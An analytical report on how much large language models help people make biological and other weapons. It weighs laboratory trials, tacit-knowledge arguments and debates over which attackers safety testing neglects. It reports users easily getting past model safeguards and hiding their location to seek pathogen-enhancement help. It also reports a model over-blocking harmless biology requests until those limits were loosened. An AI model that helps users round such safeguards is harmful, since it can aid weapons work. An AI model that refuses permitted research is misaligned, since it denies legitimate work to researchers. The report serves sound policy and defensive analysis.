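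Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. The transcripts cannot settle the argument because the people asking knew far more biology than a novice, chose which conversations to share, and had no control group. They do show that the models sometimes gave answers that specialists found alarming.

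Nelson told the newspaper that the safeguards are "like a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome". People can bypass safeguards, and OpenAI said that it regularly monitors for such weaknesses.

The study by Zhang and colleagues gives her some support, though less than its headline figure suggests. They reported that 89.6% of the participants with LLMs had little difficulty getting past safeguards. An AI system classified the participants' comments, which were mostly free text, and the 89.6% includes everyone whose comments gave no sign of difficulty, even if they never mentioned safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safety rules, so the figure is also weak evidence about later safeguards.

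Those safeguards have changed since Nelson spoke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been blocking too many harmless ones. The model still blocked requests for riskier work, such as virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser restrictions.

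### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, argues that novices who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The trial results largely support this. Joe Torres, one of the Active Site researchers, said that LLMs often gave participants quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In the written study, 83% of LLM users tried to check what the models told them, yet when they were completely confident of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

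In 2024, Peppin and colleagues found the research on AI and biological risk immature, often speculative and limited in its methods and transparency. They wanted researchers to set out how AI would lead to harm and then test that account rigorously. Hong and colleagues met much of the demand for rigorous testing by registering their main measure in advance and using a control group, but they tested only some of the steps that would lead to harm. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. No published study has shown whether AI helps people make a real pathogen, or keep production going long enough to turn it into a weapon.

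In December 2025, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey, who think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, showed that commercially available models could assist with the hardest stage of one kind of virus assembly. This is good evidence that models can put into words some of what specialists had assumed only experience could teach. However, the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that a novice could follow the explanation.

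SecureBio's scientists argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but think some routes to harm do not require it. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, a task that researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. The very low success rates on the later tasks fit the sceptics' view better.

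Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is weaker in practice for newer models, because users who cannot recognise bad advice are misled less often when the advice is usually good. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes that misled the 2025 participants, and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. The models' remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement about what to try next, may hinder someone attempting something new more than someone following established methods.

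Only another trial with people can show how much the improvement matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, this would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site scheduled a follow-up for late 2026 but does not seem to have published any results by early December.

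## Which attackers and weapons Nelson says are neglected

The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance had novices work alone on tasks that imitate making a virus. Much of the AI industry's safety work assumes a similar attacker. In their February 2026 TIME article, Rebecca Hersman and Nelson argue that this focus leaves out too many of the people who might misuse AI and too many of the weapons they might want. Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction.

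### The argument in TIME

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to reduce risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from explosives. Hersman and Nelson welcome this, though they suspect the companies acted partly out of fear of legal liability. They object that the work now concentrates on a single scenario, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", in which one person uses AI to start a pandemic.

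They think this focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". The article gives no figures for how companies divide their effort, but the companies' thresholds are partial evidence of this focus. Most concern whether a model could help a non-expert make a known weapon. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is an exception because it concerns rare expert talent, which matters most to well-resourced attackers.

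Hersman and Nelson also object to treating pandemic viruses as a stand-in for other weapons. Explosives, chemical weapons such as sarin, and biological agents that do not spread from person to person all involve different technical steps from those viruses. A model could be poor at helping with one and good at helping with another, so they want a separate test for each. The trial by Gupta and colleagues supports separate testing. It covered four kinds of weapon and found the least uplift in biology, so relying on the biology result would have underestimated the uplift for the other three.

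That trial also shows that at least one company looks beyond viruses. Hersman and Nelson criticize only some companies, for publishing pandemic tests without saying whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. A biology test would also miss more general help, such as advice on evading export controls, which the article lists as another danger.

### What companies and governments each lack

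Better tests would solve only part of the problem, because someone has to decide which attackers to test for. Companies lack classified intelligence on what states and terrorist groups are trying to do, and they cannot pass laws or negotiate with other countries. Governments can do those things, but they do not fully understand what the models can do and cannot see which users are behaving suspiciously.

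In a document from early 2026, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic admitted to "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of restrictions on information. Hersman and Nelson suggest that the lack of classified data is one reason major AI companies have backtracked on safety commitments. They offer no evidence for this, and commercial pressure could explain the same behaviour.

Hersman and Nelson propose public-private partnerships designed for national security, which would combine government intelligence with data from technology companies and other organisations. Staff cleared to see both would look for threats that neither side could spot alone. The article does not say who would run the partnerships, what companies would have to hand over, or how the partnerships would protect ordinary users' privacy. Hersman and Nelson concede that the idea would take more innovation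 than anyone has attempted before.

A disclosure by Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates what such a partnership might do. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the company found five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic could see the requests and the concealment, but an intelligence agency might have known who the users were and whether they worked for a weapons programme.

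The Cabinet Office announced the British AI Biosecurity Lab the following month. The lab brings government and AI companies together, but its first tasks do not include pooling intelligence about attackers.

### People with some expertise

In May 2026 The Economist reported that Nelson is particularly concerned about people with some expertise. They do not fit the simple scheme in which LLMs help novices and biological tools help experts. Someone with partial training can get more out of an LLM than a novice can, because they know what to ask, can recognise some bad answers and have the manual skills to act on good ones. They may lack only the methods of a neighbouring field, which an LLM can explain. They might also be able to use biological tools through an AI agent.

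The TIME article opens with an example. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of test tubes into a White House office building to show officials what a chatbot had helped him plan. The story is weak evidence that AI has lowered barriers for novices, because Casagrande already knew enough to judge the chatbot's answers.

The terms "lone attacker" and "novice" should not be used interchangeably, because a biologist with a doctorate could also act alone. Such a person has the expertise that worries Nelson, but is also an individual, and the TIME article says individuals get too much attention. The two positions are compatible if the fault in current testing is that it concentrates on untrained individuals.

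Richard Moulange, Nelson's colleague at CLTR, argued at length against concentrating on novices in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. Wiblin, the host, recorded it in January 2026, before Moulange's secondment to the UK government, and notes that the views are entirely Moulange's own. Moulange drew on a 2024 CLTR report he co-wrote, which sorted attackers into five types. Luca Righetti's paper for GovAI uses a very similar list and adds rough budgets.

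| Attacker | People and budget, according to GovAI | Uplift, according to Moulange |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | One to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree; $10,000 to $1 million | Little evidence so far |
| Highly capable individuals | One to five people with relevant doctorates; $10,000 to $1 million | Growing evidence from trials |
| Somewhat capable groups | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates; $1 million to $100 million | Probably substantial, but with less public evidence |
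| Moderately capable groups | A larger team with purpose-built facilities; $10 million to $1 billion | Probably substantial, but with less public evidence |
| Highly capable groups | A world-class team, probably with state links; $100 million to $10 billion | Little for known pathogens, but possibly some for worse ones |

Moulange expects the most uplift in the middle of this list. Wiblin suggested picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise, much like the one in Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model. Advice makes the most difference on the steep middle part of the curve, because people at the bottom fail however much coaching they get and people at the top don't need any. Moulange agreed that this was the argument CLTR had tried to make in 2024.

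Which attackers AI helps most depends on the weapon. Wiblin pointed out that for something nobody has ever made, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to make the difference, and Moulange added top academic laboratories. For the simplest attacks, novices might gain the most, because everyone else could manage without AI. This is another reason to test for different weapons separately.

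Moulange suspects that companies chose novices for their trials partly for convenience. Undergraduates are cheap and easy to find, people with doctorates are hard to recruit in large numbers, and members of a foreign weapons programme will not volunteer. He rejects the assumption that AI must help novices before it helps experts, noting that AI coding tools help software engineers more than people who have never programmed. If he is right, a company that waits for a clear result in novices will recognise the danger late.

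The evidence tends to support Nelson's view but doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's trials have found growing uplift among people with doctorates, but the samples are small and the participants write plans instead of carrying them out. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users in the company's five cases as scientists. That fits Nelson's concern, but five is a very small number, and a trained person's questions may be more likely to be flagged than a beginner's.

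Moulange also worries about states, whose capabilities differ enormously. The GovAI paper cites estimates that South Africa's biological weapons programme cost about $30 million and the Soviet Union's about $35 billion. AI might help a weaker state catch up with known methods and a stronger one go beyond them. Moulange's example of a weaker state is North Korea. The US State Department's public reports suggest that it cannot yet do everything an advanced programme could, but their paragraph on it has been getting longer. He acknowledged that this could partly reflect what Washington is now willing to say in public.

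### How the size of the uplift changes the ranking

Novices' one obvious advantage over experts is that there are far more of them. An example with invented numbers illustrates when this matters. Suppose that 100,000 novices and 1,000 trained people want to carry out an attack, and that each novice has a 1 in 10 million chance of success while each trained person has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 for the novices and 0.1 for the trained people.

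| Invented case | Novices | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes without AI | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Added if AI triples everyone's chances | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Added if AI multiplies only novices' chances by 100 | 0.99 | 0 |

If AI triples everyone's chances, trained people account for ten times as much of the added danger as novices do. Novices account for all of it if AI multiplies their chances by 100 and helps no one else. The two groups add equally to the danger if AI triples the trained people's chances and multiplies the novices' by 21.

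Nobody has measured uplift well enough to say which case is closer to the truth. The laboratory trial doesn't rule out a 21-fold gain, even though its plausible range for a novice's uplift stopped at 2.62, because that range is for a single typical task. If a 2.62-fold gain applied at each of four independent stages, the overall chance of success would rise about 47 times. At the trial's central estimate of 1.42, it would rise only about fourfold. Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to give more uplift.

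The number of people who want to carry out a biological attack is just as uncertain. Transformer noted that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Very few trained people seem to want to attempt one, which limits how much danger AI can add by making people more capable.

### The case for studying lone attackers

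Righetti gives the most detailed argument for taking lone attackers seriously. In a GovAI paper, he estimates the yearly chance that an individual, or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He puts it at 0.15% without further help from AI and 1.0% with it. His estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

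The higher figure, 1.0%, assumes that a randomised trial shows AI enabling another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also assumes that AI helps people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory, and that nobody adds further safeguards in response. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no gain in the share of novices who completed all three core tasks, so the 1.0% applies to a possible future system.

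These estimates are still very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower figure and 0.15% to 13% for the higher one. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

Under Righetti's assumptions, AI could also change who is most likely to attack. Multiplying out his central figures for each group, before allowing for people the authorities stop, suggests that biologists with laboratory doctorates account for about half of the capable attempts expected today. In the AI scenario their share falls to about a tenth, while people with only a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject account for about 70%. He assumes that AI raises the proportion of these graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%, and that those who could make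 one become twice as likely to try. This resembles the invented case in which a very large gain for novices outweighs everything else.

He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could change their chances the most, and because an epidemic could kill far more people than most other attacks. Focusing on them is also practical, because an AI company's safeguards may stop an individual who depends on its chatbot, while outsiders, as Wiblin observed, can do little about a state programme. Jia and colleagues add that relying on people's inexperience in the laboratory is a poor security strategy.

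None of this contradicts Hersman and Nelson's main point. Righetti calls his scenario "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway" and says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis. Because he leaves them out, he suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with these capabilities.

### Whether wider testing would distract from the worst outcomes

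Hersman and Nelson want a "fundamental rebalancing" towards more probable threats as well as the most destructive ones. Time spent on smaller attacks could leave less time for preventing a pandemic. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. Righetti's estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers, even without further help from AI, is equivalent to about 140 such attacks a year. The bottom of his range is equivalent to about ten a year, which is still more than the world has seen.

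Their answer is that smaller attacks may give early warning of larger ones. Someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today, they write, "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and a safety system that reacts only to pandemics would miss the signs. Aum Shinrikyo partly supports this, because the cult pursued both chemical and biological weapons, and evidence of one could have led investigators to the other. But its biological attempts came two years before its chemical attack on the subway, so that attack would have been a late warning.

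The early-warning argument also supports monitoring more strongly than testing, because a warning comes from noticing what a particular user is asking for, while a test measures what a model can do. Testing still helps by showing which kinds of request deserve attention. Written tests like the one by Gupta and colleagues can cover several weapons at once.
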